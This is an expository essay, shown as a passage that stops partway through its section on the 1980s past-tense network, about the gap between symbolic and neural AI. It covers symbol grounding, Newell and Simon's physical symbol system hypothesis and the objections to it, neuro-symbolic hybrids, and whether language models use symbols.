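# Symbolic and neural AI: the gap between them and the attempts to learn symbols from perception

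## Symbols, vectors and the gap between them

Symbolic AI and neural networks are the two main traditions in artificial intelligence, and both go back to the 1950s. A symbolic program works on discrete expressions, such as logical formulas or lists of facts, using rules a person can read. A neural network works on long lists of numbers and learns its behaviour from examples. The symbolic tradition produced the first theorem provers, planners and medical expert systems, while networks now dominate vision, speech and language. Each is weak roughly where the other is strong, and researchers have tried to combine them since the late 1980s. Combining them is difficult because a program that reasons with symbols needs symbols that stand for things in the world, and a person or a learning process has to connect those symbols to input such as camera images.

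In this literature, a symbol is a discrete pattern that can stand for something and can be part of larger expressions. A subsymbolic representation is a vector of continuous numbers, none of which needs to stand for a nameable thing. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky explained the term "subsymbolic" in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), a defence of neural network research under its older name. Where a symbolic model uses one symbol, he used the activities of many small processing units, and he called these activities subsymbols.

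### One scene in two forms

Take a photograph of a red block resting on a blue one. A symbolic program might store the scene as

block(a) ∧ block(b) ∧ red(a) ∧ blue(b) ∧ on(a, b)

Here ∧ means "and", the letters a and b name the two blocks, and words like red and on are predicates, symbols that are true or false of one or more objects. A network that receives the same photograph ends up with something like

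(0.82, −0.11, 0.47, 0.05, −0.63, …)

and so on for several hundred numbers. Each number is the activation of one unit. The influence of unit i on unit j is the activation of i times the strength, or weight, of the connection between them, and unit j computes its own activation from all the influences that reach it. Whatever the network has learned sits in the weights.

The formula is easy to take apart and rebuild. Swapping a and b in the last term gives on(b, a), which uses the same symbols to describe the opposite arrangement. Inference is also exact. Suppose one rule states that anything on an object is above it, and another that if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. Together with these rules, on(a, b) and on(b, c) imply above(a, c), whatever the blocks look like. The same rules apply to cups and books without retraining. Smolensky favored networks but acknowledged three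 advantages of written rules: many people can access the knowledge, different people can check that a conclusion follows, and a beginner can apply the rules with very little experience of the subject.

None of this helps anyone get from the photograph to the formula. The block may be brownish red or half in shadow, but red(a) has to be true or false, and one wrong entry can spoil every conclusion that depends on it. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) name three old problems with the logical programme: knowledge is nearly always incomplete, few statements are categorically true, and sensory data come in enormous quantities. To illustrate the third, they count 2^(16×16) propositions for a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels. That is the number of possible images; 256 propositions, one per pixel, would describe any one of them. The difficulty remains, however, because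 nobody can write out which of the 2^256 images show a block.

Vectors have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A small change in the lighting shifts the numbers a little but usually doesn't change the final answer, and a network can learn to detect red from photographs without anyone defining redness. But no part of the vector plainly corresponds to "on". If a network had one pattern of activations for each ingredient and represented a scene by adding them up, a red block on a blue one would be red + blue + block + on. A blue block on a red one would produce the same sum. The sum lacks variable binding, which attaches a particular value to a role, so that "John loves Mary" differs from "Mary loves John". Real networks do better than a plain sum because their units can respond to combinations. In the 1980s, researchers had a long dispute over how much better networks can do, and whether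 they can do it without becoming symbol systems.

### How the traditions parted

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, in 1955 and 1956. It worked on expressions such as "(p or p) implies p" by rules that depend only on their form. For example, replacing p with "p or q" throughout gives another true expression. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) gave the program the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. It proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each. They estimated that their best exhaustive method would have needed hundreds or thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. The program was faster because it had rules of thumb about what to try first and a good supply of earlier results.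 It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the preceding theorems in memory, but needed fifteen minutes with the axioms and one useful earlier theorem, and failed with the axioms alone.

From 1957 the same three men developed the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which separated the method of solving problems from knowledge of any subject. Its core compared the current object with the desired one, picked out a difference, and looked for an operator that would reduce it. Newell (1963) reports in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* that the core took up 4,700 words of computer memory and contained no facts about logic or any puzzle. People wrote those facts separately for each kind of task, and this version had two such packages, one for symbolic logic (2,100 words) and one for the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river (900 words). The same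 core could therefore work on different kinds of task, but only after a programmer had chosen the objects, the operators and the differences that mattered. In 1976 Newell and Simon drew from such work their physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that general intelligence requires a system that builds and manipulates symbols, and that such a system can achieve it if it is large enough and suitably organised.

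The founding paper of the neural tradition, Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958), appeared in the same volume of *Psychological Review* as the Logic Theorist paper. Rosenblatt asked how a nervous system senses, stores and uses information. He framed his answer in "probability theory rather than symbolic logic" because, he argued, only the overall organisation of such systems can be known. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights after each mistake.

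Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, examined what such a device can compute. The best-known function it cannot compute is "exclusive or", which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. Two zeros must give 0, so t is at least 0. Each input alone must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, and hence greater than t, so the device outputs 1 for two ones, where it should output 0. No choice of weights can therefore compute exclusive or. Adding a layer of units between input and output makes it possible, but in 1969 nobody had an efficient way to train such a layer. A university course text, *Chapter 9: Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, describes how people came to retell a proof about single-layer perceptrons as a proof that networks were a dead end.

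Symbolic AI was more successful than neural AI for the next fifteen years, and its commercial success was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from interviews with specialists. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections using about 450 rules, did as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors. XCON cut the time needed to configure a computer order from as much as 90 days to about 90 minutes. But the rules took a lot of work, because someone had to extract each one from an expert, keep thousands of them consistent, and foresee every case. Stevan Harnad, a psychologist, described a typical failure, in which a program answers questions about a scene sensibly until it turns out to lack the fact that a telephone does not vanish when somebody hangs up and leaves the room.

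In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams revived networks with intermediate layers by training them with backpropagation. This method calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error, which researchers had lacked a way to do in 1969. Networks still lagged behind other methods on most practical tasks until about 2012, when researchers including Hinton's group used graphics processors to train much larger ones on big collections of labelled images. Similar advances in speech recognition and translation soon followed. Because the networks had learned these tasks without hand-written rules, researchers could not tell what they had learned by reading the weights.

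### How a symbol gets its meaning

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990), published between the revival of 1986 and the breakthrough of 2012, stated the problem on which most later attempts to join symbolic and neural AI depend. Harnad defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine and recombine purely by their shape, and that as a whole can be interpreted systematically. The rules must be expressed within the system, so a thermostat does not qualify, even though it behaves as if it followed a rule about 70 degrees. Harnad also excluded neural networks, because their patterns fail to decompose and recombine systematically.

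Harnad asked where the interpretation comes from. He imagined a person trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more characters, which lead to further entries, in what he called a "symbol/symbol merry-go-round". Learning a second language this way is very hard, though codebreakers manage something like it because they already have a language and know a good deal about the world. Harnad thought learning a first language this way was impossible, and adding all of Chinese literature to the dictionary would not help. A purely symbolic model of the mind is in the position of the first-language learner, and its symbols have meaning only for the programmer.

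In John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. Harnad presented this as another example of the same problem. But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle was criticizing neural networks as well as symbolic programs, while Harnad was criticizing only symbolic AI and thought his problem could be solved.

The usual reply was that the symbol system only had to be connected to the world in the right way, for example through a camera. Harnad answered that picking out the objects that symbols refer to is most of cognition, and he proposed doing it from the bottom up with two kinds of non-symbolic representation. An iconic representation is an analogue copy of what an object projects onto the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. Laying one icon over another shows how alike two views are,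 but not whether either is a view of a horse, because icons of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from the things they might be confused with, and the name "horse" is attached to this representation. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both connected to categorical representations, "horse & stripes" can define "zebra", and someone who has never seen a zebra could use the definition to recognise one. Harnad proposed using neural networks to find the features. A network takes icons as input, and its weights are adjusted using feedback about the correct names until it names the icons correctly.

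Harnad's proposal was a sketch with no running system behind it, and parts of it are weaker than the zebra example suggests. "Horse & stripes" also fits a brown horse behind a striped fence, because "&" does not attach the stripes to the horse, so the binding problem recurs when symbols are combined. The feedback also presupposes a teacher who already has the category "horse" and a word for it. Harnad himself limited the grounding problem to theories of the mind. He held that an engineer whose program performs well has no need of intrinsic meaning, though he expected grounding to bring gains in robotics and machine vision. Later work mostly takes up this engineering version, in which symbol grounding means connecting symbols to the things they stand for through perception and action.

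### The parts of a hybrid

A neuro-symbolic system combines learned neural parts with explicit symbolic reasoning, but researchers disagree about which systems qualify. Belle and Marcus count a language model that hands work to a code interpreter as neuro-symbolic. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, exclude mere tool use and count a system only if symbolic structures with well-defined semantics take a direct part in learning or inference. A few components recur under either definition.

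The most common neural component is a classifier, a network that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a score for each class and turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, usually by the formula pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Scores of 2.0 for red, 1.0 for orange and 0.1 for blue become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. These numbers have the form of probabilities, and people read them that way, but the network is not guaranteed to be right 66 times in 100 when it outputs 0.66.

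Training by gradient starts from a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. If the block is in fact red, a common choice is −ln(0.66), or about 0.42, which would fall to zero if the network gave red a probability of 1. For each weight, the computer works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In this example the step raises the score for red and lowers the other two. Training consists almost entirely of repeating this over many thousands of pictures. The method needs an output that varies smoothly. If the calculation includes a hard true-or-false test, a slight change in a weight usually changes nothing, so the slope is zero and doesn't show which way to move the weight. Much of the inventive work on neuro-symbolic systems aims to get around this problem.

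An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained without labels. The encoder turns a picture into a short code, the decoder tries to rebuild the picture from the code, and the loss is the difference between the original and the copy. Because the code is much smaller than the picture, it has to capture whatever matters most for the rebuilding, which could as easily be the brightness of the background as the position of a block. If the code consists of a few dozen bits, the bits begin to look like symbols, although nobody has named them.

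On the symbolic side, a logical rule states what follows from what. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a self-driving car as their example:

pedestrian ∨ red_light → stop

The sign ∨ means "or", and the arrow means "if … then". Pedestrian and red_light are concepts, which are symbols whose values a network predicts from raw input, in this case the picture from a dashboard camera. This network is called the concept extractor. The rule is then applied to the predicted values and needs no training.

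A planning operator describes an action by its preconditions and its effects. For putting one block on another, it might read:

- stack(x, y)
- preconditions: holding(x), clear(y)
- effects: on(x, y), clear(x) and hand_empty become true; holding(x) and clear(y) become false

Given a similar operator for picking up a block, a planner can search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present facts to the goal on(a, b), in this case picking up a and then stacking it on b. It can do this even for towers that no one has built. But a logically valid plan can still fail if the predicates are wrong. If the vision system outputs clear(b) when a marble is lying on block b, block a falls off.

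### What to ask of such a system

Systems built from similar parts can differ greatly in how much a person did beforehand and how much the system learned. A few questions help show these differences.

1. Who supplies the vocabulary, the list of available symbols? In GPS the programmers did. In the driving example the engineers choose pedestrian and red_light before training starts.
2. Who supplies the meanings? GPS had no senses, so the meanings stayed with its programmers. The car's concept extractor has to learn which pictures go with which concept, and the name red_light does nothing to make it learn the right ones.
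3. Who supplies the rules? People wrote the traffic rule, as they wrote MYCIN's 450. A program can also learn rules or operators from data, which is harder, and harder still if it is learning the meanings at the same time.
4. What signal trains the system? Labels on every concept are the most informative and the most expensive. Cheaper signals include a label on the final answer alone, the success or failure of an action, or the picture itself, as in an autoencoder.
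5. What shows that the symbols are right? Correct final answers may not. If the car's red_light switches on for pedestrians as well as for red lights, every "stop" still comes out correct, as Marconato and colleagues point out. The mistake comes to light only if someone checks the concept against the pictures, or if a new rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently, for instance by letting a car in an emergency pass a red light when the road is clear of people.

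## The physical symbol system hypothesis as a claim about general intelligence

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used their Turing Award lecture in October 1975 to explain what they had learned from twenty years of programs such as the Logic Theorist and GPS. The lecture was printed the following March, so the hypothesis is usually dated 1976. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) treated every new program as an experiment whose workings researchers could inspect. They thought these experiments pointed to a general law, similar in kind to the doctrine that living things consist of cells or the theory that germs cause disease. Such laws are short and qualitative, and scientists use them mainly to decide what to look for.

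### What counts as a physical symbol system

In the lecture, a symbol is a physical pattern that can occur as part of an expression. An expression consists of instances of symbols in some physical relation, such as one standing next to another. A physical symbol system contains expressions and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them, so its collection of expressions changes over time. The system exists in a world that also contains objects other than its expressions. The word "physical" means that such systems obey the laws of physics and that engineers can build them. It also means that the symbols need not be the ones people write and speak.

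Designation and interpretation connect expressions to objects and processes. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. For a robot working with the blocks from the earlier example, the symbol a designates the red block if the robot can use a to reach for that block or steer round it. The expression stack(a, b) designates an action, and the robot interprets the expression by stacking the block.

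Newell and Simon also required that a symbol can designate any expression, and that every process the machine is capable of has an expression that designates it. The machine must be able to create any expression and change it in arbitrary ways. Expressions must last until something changes or deletes them, and their number must be essentially unlimited. Such a system strongly resembles a general-purpose computer, and even more closely a machine that runs Lisp, the list-processing language that John McCarthy created in 1959–60.

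Newell and Simon's historical account explains why they gave designation so much weight. Logicians had made progress by treating proof as a game with meaningless tokens, and the zeros and ones on the tape of Turing's imaginary computer did not stand for anything either. Designation entered computing in 1956 with list processing, in which one list could hold the memory address of another. Colleagues kept asking which list finally held the data, and found it strange that there were only symbols leading to other symbol structures. But an address leads only to another place in the same memory, not to an object in the world such as a block on a table. Rutgers University's *Lecture 2 Quotes*, a set of course notes, describes the passage as very misleading and as the source of many later misunderstandings.

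According to Newell and Simon's hypothesis, physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised further to exhibit general intelligence. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. Their standard for general intelligence was the range of human action. The system should behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

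A single generally intelligent system that is not a symbol system would refute the necessity claim. The sufficiency claim is much harder to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed program was too small or badly organised. The comparison with germ theory is less apt than it looks, because germ theory allows exceptions and a claim about every intelligent system does not. As Newell and Simon noted, many diseases are not caused by germs, yet the theory survives because doctors use it only as a guide to what kind of cause to look for.

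### Search, and the evidence for the hypothesis

Newell and Simon proposed a second law, the heuristic search hypothesis, to explain how symbol systems solve problems. It states that solutions are represented as symbol structures, and that a symbol system finds them by generating structures and modifying them step by step until one passes a test. One of their examples is the equation AX + B = CX + D, where the test accepts any value of X that makes the two sides equal. A poor generator would try one number after another. A better one reaches the solution without taking a wrong step. It compares the equation with the form "X = something", finds an unwanted CX on the right, and subtracts it from both sides. It then removes the unwanted B from the left and divides by A − C, which gives X = (D − B)/(A − C), provided that A and C differ.

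Most problems offer several options at each step, so the number of possible paths multiplies as a search goes deeper. With ten options at every step, a search six steps deep has a million paths. Some chess programs of the time searched trees of that size, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred branches. Newell and Simon attributed the difference to knowledge, since a chess master recognises about 50,000 patterns and each can suggest a move. They therefore held that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, and that a system that knows enough about a problem hardly has to search at all.

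Newell and Simon's last example requires finding a new way to represent a problem, a step that no program could yet take. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. Trying every arrangement is hopeless, but the problem becomes easy once somebody thinks of counting colours. The missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A domino always covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Newell and Simon considered the discovery of such representations largely unexplored, and the hypothesis does not explain how a system might learn its vocabulary or its rules from experience.

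Newell and Simon's evidence for sufficiency was that working programs existed. Chess programs had gone from legal play to the level of human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years they were competing with serious amateurs. Other programs scheduled work, interpreted visual scenes or handled some natural language. Newell and Simon acknowledged that few programs worked at a professional level, and that those that had to see, hear or move about in real space were nowhere near human performance. They attributed part of the human advantage in perception to the special parallel structure of the eye and ear, which is awkward for the claim that symbol manipulation is enough.

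The evidence for necessity came from studies of how people solve problems. Psychologists recorded volunteers thinking aloud as they worked, then wrote programs to reproduce the steps. Several of the basic mechanisms of GPS came from such records. The records were real evidence about deliberate problem solving, but they captured only the thinking that people could put into words.

Newell and Simon also cited the lack of serious rivals as evidence for the hypothesis. They argued that neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and that both were vague enough to restate in terms of information processing and absorb into the hypothesis. But the lack of rivals is weak evidence if the hypothesis can absorb them so easily. Newell and Simon did insist that the hypothesis was an empirical generalisation, not a theorem,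 and that it "could indeed be false".

### The objections and Nilsson's replies

Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher known for his work on planning and robots, reviewed the main objections in 2007 and defended the hypothesis against them. The most famous came from John Searle, who concluded from his Chinese Room thought experiment that manipulating symbols by their form does not produce meaning. Nilsson replied that the definition of a physical symbol system already includes designation, with perception and action connecting symbols to objects wherever necessary, so objections that the symbols lack grounding do not apply.

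Nilsson is right about the text, but Searle had anticipated the argument. He argued that if the room sits inside a robot, the camera signals reach the man inside as more symbols that he does not understand. A stronger defence is that Searle's argument concerns understanding, while the hypothesis concerns action. Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the 1976 claim would stand even if his argument succeeded completely. Harnad's grounding problem is harder to dismiss, because including designation in a definition does not explain how a system acquires it. If acquiring it takes a neural network or some other non-symbolic process, then symbol manipulation is not sufficient by itself.

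Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, agreed that a robot's representations need a connection to the physical world, but he thought that once they have it, the need for symbols soon fades. "The world is its own best model," he wrote, because it is always up to date and complete. His robot Herbert collected soda cans from offices. A laser-based finder drove the robot until its arm faced a can, but did not send the arm a message. The arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped and began to reach. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed and the arm drew back. If someone handed Herbert a can, the arm would therefore respond as if the robot had found it.

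Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, responded that robots like these do use symbols. In Brooks's wandering robots, the lowest layer of control turns sonar readings into a simple map every second. One process stops the robot if an object is directly ahead, and others combine the readings into a repulsive force and use it to turn the robot away from obstacles. Vera and Simon called these robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems" because, in their view, sensory information becomes symbols and the symbols determine movements.

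Their better argument used a program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks of different sizes have to be moved from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The program looks for the largest disk that is not yet on the goal peg and moves it there if it can. If another disk is in the way, the program tries to move that one first. It stores no plan and no model of the puzzle, and if somebody else moves a disk, it continues from the new position. Yet it consists entirely of symbolic rules, so acting directly on what one sees is compatible with using symbols. Whether a sonar reading counts as a symbol is more doubtful, because by that standard it is hard to think of a control device that does not use symbols.

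Brooks's robots are not counterexamples to the hypothesis, because they are not generally intelligent. He expected language and reasoning to be rather simple once a machine could move and react. Vera and Simon observed in 1993 that nobody had reported even the insect-level intelligence he had aimed to reach by 1990. Nilsson answered such examples by saying that mindless constructs yield only mindless behaviour, but this assumes too much, since single neurons are presumably mindless too.

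The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that human skill depends on having a body and growing up among other people. He argued that experts act mostly on intuition, and that nobody could write down their background knowledge as facts and rules. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who held a similar view, gave the example of a driver who rounds a bend without thinking about how far to turn the wheel. Simon's side explained intuition as pattern recognition, citing the 50,000 patterns a chess master knows. Recognising a pattern is fast and feels effortless, but a program can do it too. Vera and Simon agreed that people acquire almost everything they know through others, but thought this made no difference to a model of problem solving, so long as somebody gave the model the same knowledge.

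Dreyfus doubted that anyone could supply this background knowledge, and the trouble that expert systems had with everyday facts suggests that he was largely right about hand-written rules. But neural networks have since learned a great deal of social and practical background from text and pictures, without a human body or a childhood. This is evidence against his wider claim about computers, though it gives Newell and Simon little support, because nobody gave the networks this knowledge in symbolic form.

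Other critics thought computation was the wrong way to describe thought. Smolensky treated neural networks as continuous dynamical systems, whose states change smoothly according to equations, and compared explanations of them to those in physics. The philosopher Tim van Gelder later took the governor of James Watt's steam engine as his model. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms swing outward and gradually close the steam valve. The speed, arms and valve continuously influence one another. The device never measures the speed, compares it with a target and then issues a command. If thought works like this, describing it as operations on expressions gets the mechanism wrong.

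Nilsson conceded that perception often calls for statistical methods and neural networks, which are easiest to understand as processing analogue signals. A digital computer can simulate any such process, but a description of the simulation in symbols may be too cumbersome to use. He therefore let a system contain both symbolic and analogue processing. The Rutgers notes suggest instead that, because the definition mentions only structured patterns and processes that operate on them, the patterns could represent quantities and the processes could follow equations. The wording allows this reading, but the reading removes most of the contrast that made the hypothesis interesting, because a neural network's vectors might then qualify without further argument.

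The last objection is that the brain is not a computer. Brains are parallel, use partly analogue signals and tolerate damage, while a conventional computer works mostly in sequence on binary signals and may stop if one part fails. Nilsson held that the brain is computational all the same. These differences do not show otherwise, since parallel and fault-tolerant computers exist. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, a reply to Vera and Simon's paper of the same main title, objected more specifically that it is a category error to assume that neural processes resemble the symbols people create and use. He argued that representations in the brain are neither unchanging forms nor sentences in an inner language. Vera and Simon, by contrast, held that the activation of a neuron could be a symbol, just as a tiny magnetic field can.

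This is the most serious objection to the necessity half of the hypothesis, for which human beings were the main evidence. If researchers analyzed the brain and found no lasting expressions that other processes build and take apart, human beings would be a counterexample. Vera and Simon acknowledged that it was unknown how the brain represents symbols, and Nilsson's general point that the brain computes does not explain how it does so.

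### Three readings of the hypothesis

Vera and Simon counted the neural network in one version of Navlab, a self-driving vehicle, as symbolic. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) defended ALVINN, a network that steered such a vehicle. They wrote that Vera and Simon had stretched the hypothesis too far by forcing ALVINN into an "already bulging symbolist tent". The complaint is fair, and it also applies to several of the replies above, which work only if "symbol" covers almost any signal. The strength of the hypothesis depends on which of three things it means.

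In its weakest form, the hypothesis is that intelligence requires a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Newell's *The Knowledge Level* (1981) gives this reading some support by describing symbol systems as universal computational systems "viewed from a different angle". Every laptop is then a symbol system, including one that runs a neural network. The sufficiency claim becomes nearly trivial, because it holds if at least one program, of any design, can produce general intelligence. Nothing that runs on a computer, including a language model, could count against the hypothesis. The necessity claim would not be much more informative, since a person with enough paper and time can also follow any program.

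In 1976, Newell and Simon wrote that the hypothesis goes far beyond universality and makes a "specific architectural assertion" about intelligent systems. On this stronger reading, the symbols a system uses to think about its task must be working parts of the machine. In the earlier example, a network computed a vector beginning with 0.82 from a photograph of a red block. The laptop stores 0.82 as a pattern of bits, which its multiplication routine treats as a symbol for a number, not for a block. The laptop is a symbol system in the architectural sense, but the network is one only if something in it plays the part of on(a, b), as an expression that lasts and that other processes can read and alter.

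The architectural reading has the strength of being falsifiable, but the evidence for it has weakened since 1976. Nobody has built a generally intelligent program from symbols alone. Neural networks have overtaken symbolic programs in vision, speech and language, where the symbolic programs of the 1970s were already struggling. None of this strictly refutes sufficiency, for the reason given earlier, but Newell and Simon based their argument on the successes of symbolic programs, and most recent successes have come from neural networks. On this reading, whether a symbol system is necessary for general intelligence depends on what researchers find inside brains and neural networks.

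A third reading treats the hypothesis as a claim about explanation. An engineer can describe the same computer in terms of circuits or, at the symbol level, in terms of a program and its data structures. Newell proposed a level above the program, the knowledge level, at which an observer assumes that a system acts rationally and predicts what it will do from its goals and knowledge. On the explanatory reading, the symbol level is the best place to explain general intelligence, whatever the parts below it are like. Nilsson leaned toward this reading when he said that what counts as symbolic depends on the most parsimonious vocabulary and the most useful programming constructs. But it is hard to say which explanation is best, because a short symbolic one may predict a system's correct answers very well while a longer one in terms of vectors also predicts its mistakes.

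### Rosenbloom's hybrid version

In 2023 Paul Rosenbloom, who had developed the cognitive architecture Soar with Newell and John Laird, proposed replacing the original hypothesis with the claim that hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. He thought that the universality of symbol systems still made them sufficient in a weak sense, but that purely symbolic programs no longer supplied convincing evidence that they were sufficient in a stronger one. A symbolic architecture can simulate arithmetic through many symbolic steps, but this will be too slow if a mind has to weigh probabilities as fast as it applies rules.

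Rosenbloom reduced the definition of a symbol to an atom, something that has no smaller atoms as parts and is distinct from other atoms. A symbol can combine into expressions, designate something or carry a number, but it need not do any of these. One that carries a number is a hybrid symbol. He illustrated hybrid symbols with a small network that maps one word to another, using six input units, two intermediate layers of three units each, and six output units. Every unit is a symbol, and its activation is the attached number. A connection is a structure made of two of these symbols with a weight attached, and it designates the process of multiplying by that weight. The input vector as a whole stands for a word.

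Under this minimal definition, neural networks are evidence for the hypothesis instead of a threat to it, and nobody has to find traditional symbols inside them. Rosenbloom thought the question of whether they contain such symbols could not be resolved without more evidence. But an untrained network with random weights also has units and connections, so being a hybrid symbol system cannot explain why the trained network is intelligent and the untrained one is not. Rosenbloom recognised that networks differ in which optional properties they have, and noted that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, allow richer kinds of composition than his example. Those differences seem more promising as an explanation than the minimal definition.

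### Nilsson's prediction and language models

Nilsson defended the hypothesis and also predicted, in 2007, that any system able to prove theorems, make plans and summarise news stories would be best explained as using symbols and logical reasoning. Language models now do all three, so they provide a test of his prediction. Some of their proofs settle research problems and have passed exact checks by computer.

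Whether a language model appears to use symbols depends on which part of it one examines. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts these models with Soar, which explicitly stores and manipulates symbols in its memory, whereas a language model represents information as vectors. Yet even GPT-3, an early example, could solve school mathematics problems by writing out steps that resemble human symbolic reasoning.

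The model and those written steps together come fairly close to a physical symbol system as defined in 1976. The steps consist of discrete patterns in a definite order, each line remains available while the model writes the next, and the model's behaviour depends on the content of the lines. If the model can run programs, it can also write down the name of a process and have it carried out. Some conditions fit poorly, since the model usually adds to its text without altering what is already there, and it can take in only a limited amount at once. A defender of necessity could say that models reason better when they write their steps down because this brings them closer to a symbol system. A critic could answer that the model computes every word from vectors, and that it can do many things without writing any steps.

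In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) distinguish the roles of symbols and neural networks using the levels of analysis that the vision researcher David Marr introduced in 1982. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution looks like, and the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system actually uses. Similarly, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and their feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it. Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now show the behaviour that once counted as evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level in people, so such behaviour no longer settles whether a mind or a machine uses symbols internally. They keep symbols at the computational level because language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems that the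 networks learn to approximate.

If they are right, Nilsson's prediction was half correct. Logic helps explain what the models do when they prove a theorem, but it would not follow that the models use symbols to do it. Several kinds of evidence could settle the question.

The most direct way to test whether a model uses something like symbolic expressions is to change its activations. Suppose researchers find the part of the activations that seems to represent which block is on top, and change only that part. If the model then draws exactly the conclusions that follow from the new arrangement, across different tasks and wordings, it is handling something that behaves like an expression. Researchers have found symbol-like circuits in language models, but many are brittle. Griffiths and colleagues mention one that identifies who receives an object in a sentence but fails after small changes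 in syntax.

Mistakes are also evidence about how a system reasons. The argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers is invalid, but its conclusion is true and the argument is tempting. People and language models both let their knowledge of the world interfere with their judgement of whether an argument is valid, which a system that applied logical rules to the form of the sentences would not do. An explanation in terms of logic therefore has to add something to account for the errors, and the more it has to add, the weaker the case for it as the best explanation. This also counts against a purely symbolic account of human reasoning.

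The written steps need testing too. An experimenter can alter one line of a model's working and see whether the rest of the argument changes accordingly. If it does, the written symbols help produce the model's answer. If the model gives the same answer whatever the line contains, the symbols are closer to a commentary on that answer.

How networks are trained also provides evidence about the hypothesis. Current language models learn from enormous amounts of text and computer code, and some also learn from programs that check their reasoning. According to Griffiths and colleagues, networks trained on roughly the language or video that a child receives do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. If such a network acquired these abilities without code or formal exercises, that would show that formal symbols are not necessary in the training data. If none ever does, symbols may turn out to be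 necessary in the training data but not in the machine, a possibility that Newell and Simon did not consider.

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, does not expect networks trained on text to be enough, because there is far more to intelligence than language. The paper combines language with probabilistic programs, which are written in symbols but make random choices to express uncertainty. The architecture therefore relies on symbols for only part of the work, which Nilsson was also prepared to accept.

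Even good evidence about mechanisms would not settle when a network counts as implementing a symbol system and when it merely approximates one. Griffiths and colleagues regard this as partly a philosophical problem. For example, a circuit that tracks the roles in a sentence correctly 95 times out of 100 might be an imperfect symbol processor or a different mechanism that usually gives the same answers.

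## Can a network do without symbols? The dispute of 1986 to 1990

Researchers in the 1980s already disagreed about how to tell a symbol processor from a different mechanism that usually gives the same answers. Their dispute began with a small network that turned English verbs into the past tense. Many psychologists thought the way children learn the past tense was good evidence for rules in the mind. Young children first say "went", then start to say "goed", and only later go back to "went". Adults don't say "goed" to them, so the children seem to have found a rule and applied it too widely. They can also add "-ed" to an invented verb, turning "rick" into "ricked".

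### A network that learned the past tense

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland presented a network that makes similar mistakes without containing a rule. They compared the network to a honeycomb, which gets its regular shape from balls of wax pressing on one another, although nothing in the wax describes that shape.

A word is a sequence of sounds, but the network's input was a fixed, unordered set of units, each either on or off. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore divided each word into overlapping groups of three. "Came" becomes #kA, kAm and Am#, where A is the vowel and # marks the edge of the word. One unit for every possible group would have required about two billion connections, so they described the groups by combinations of three phonetic features, one for each sound. The group kAm fits 16 of these combinations, including "interrupted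 consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant", which also fits "map". They kept 460 combinations, which gave the network 460 input units for the verb, 460 output units for its past tense, and 211,600 connections between them. For each word they also switched on many similar combinations, to help the network apply what it learned from one word to others.

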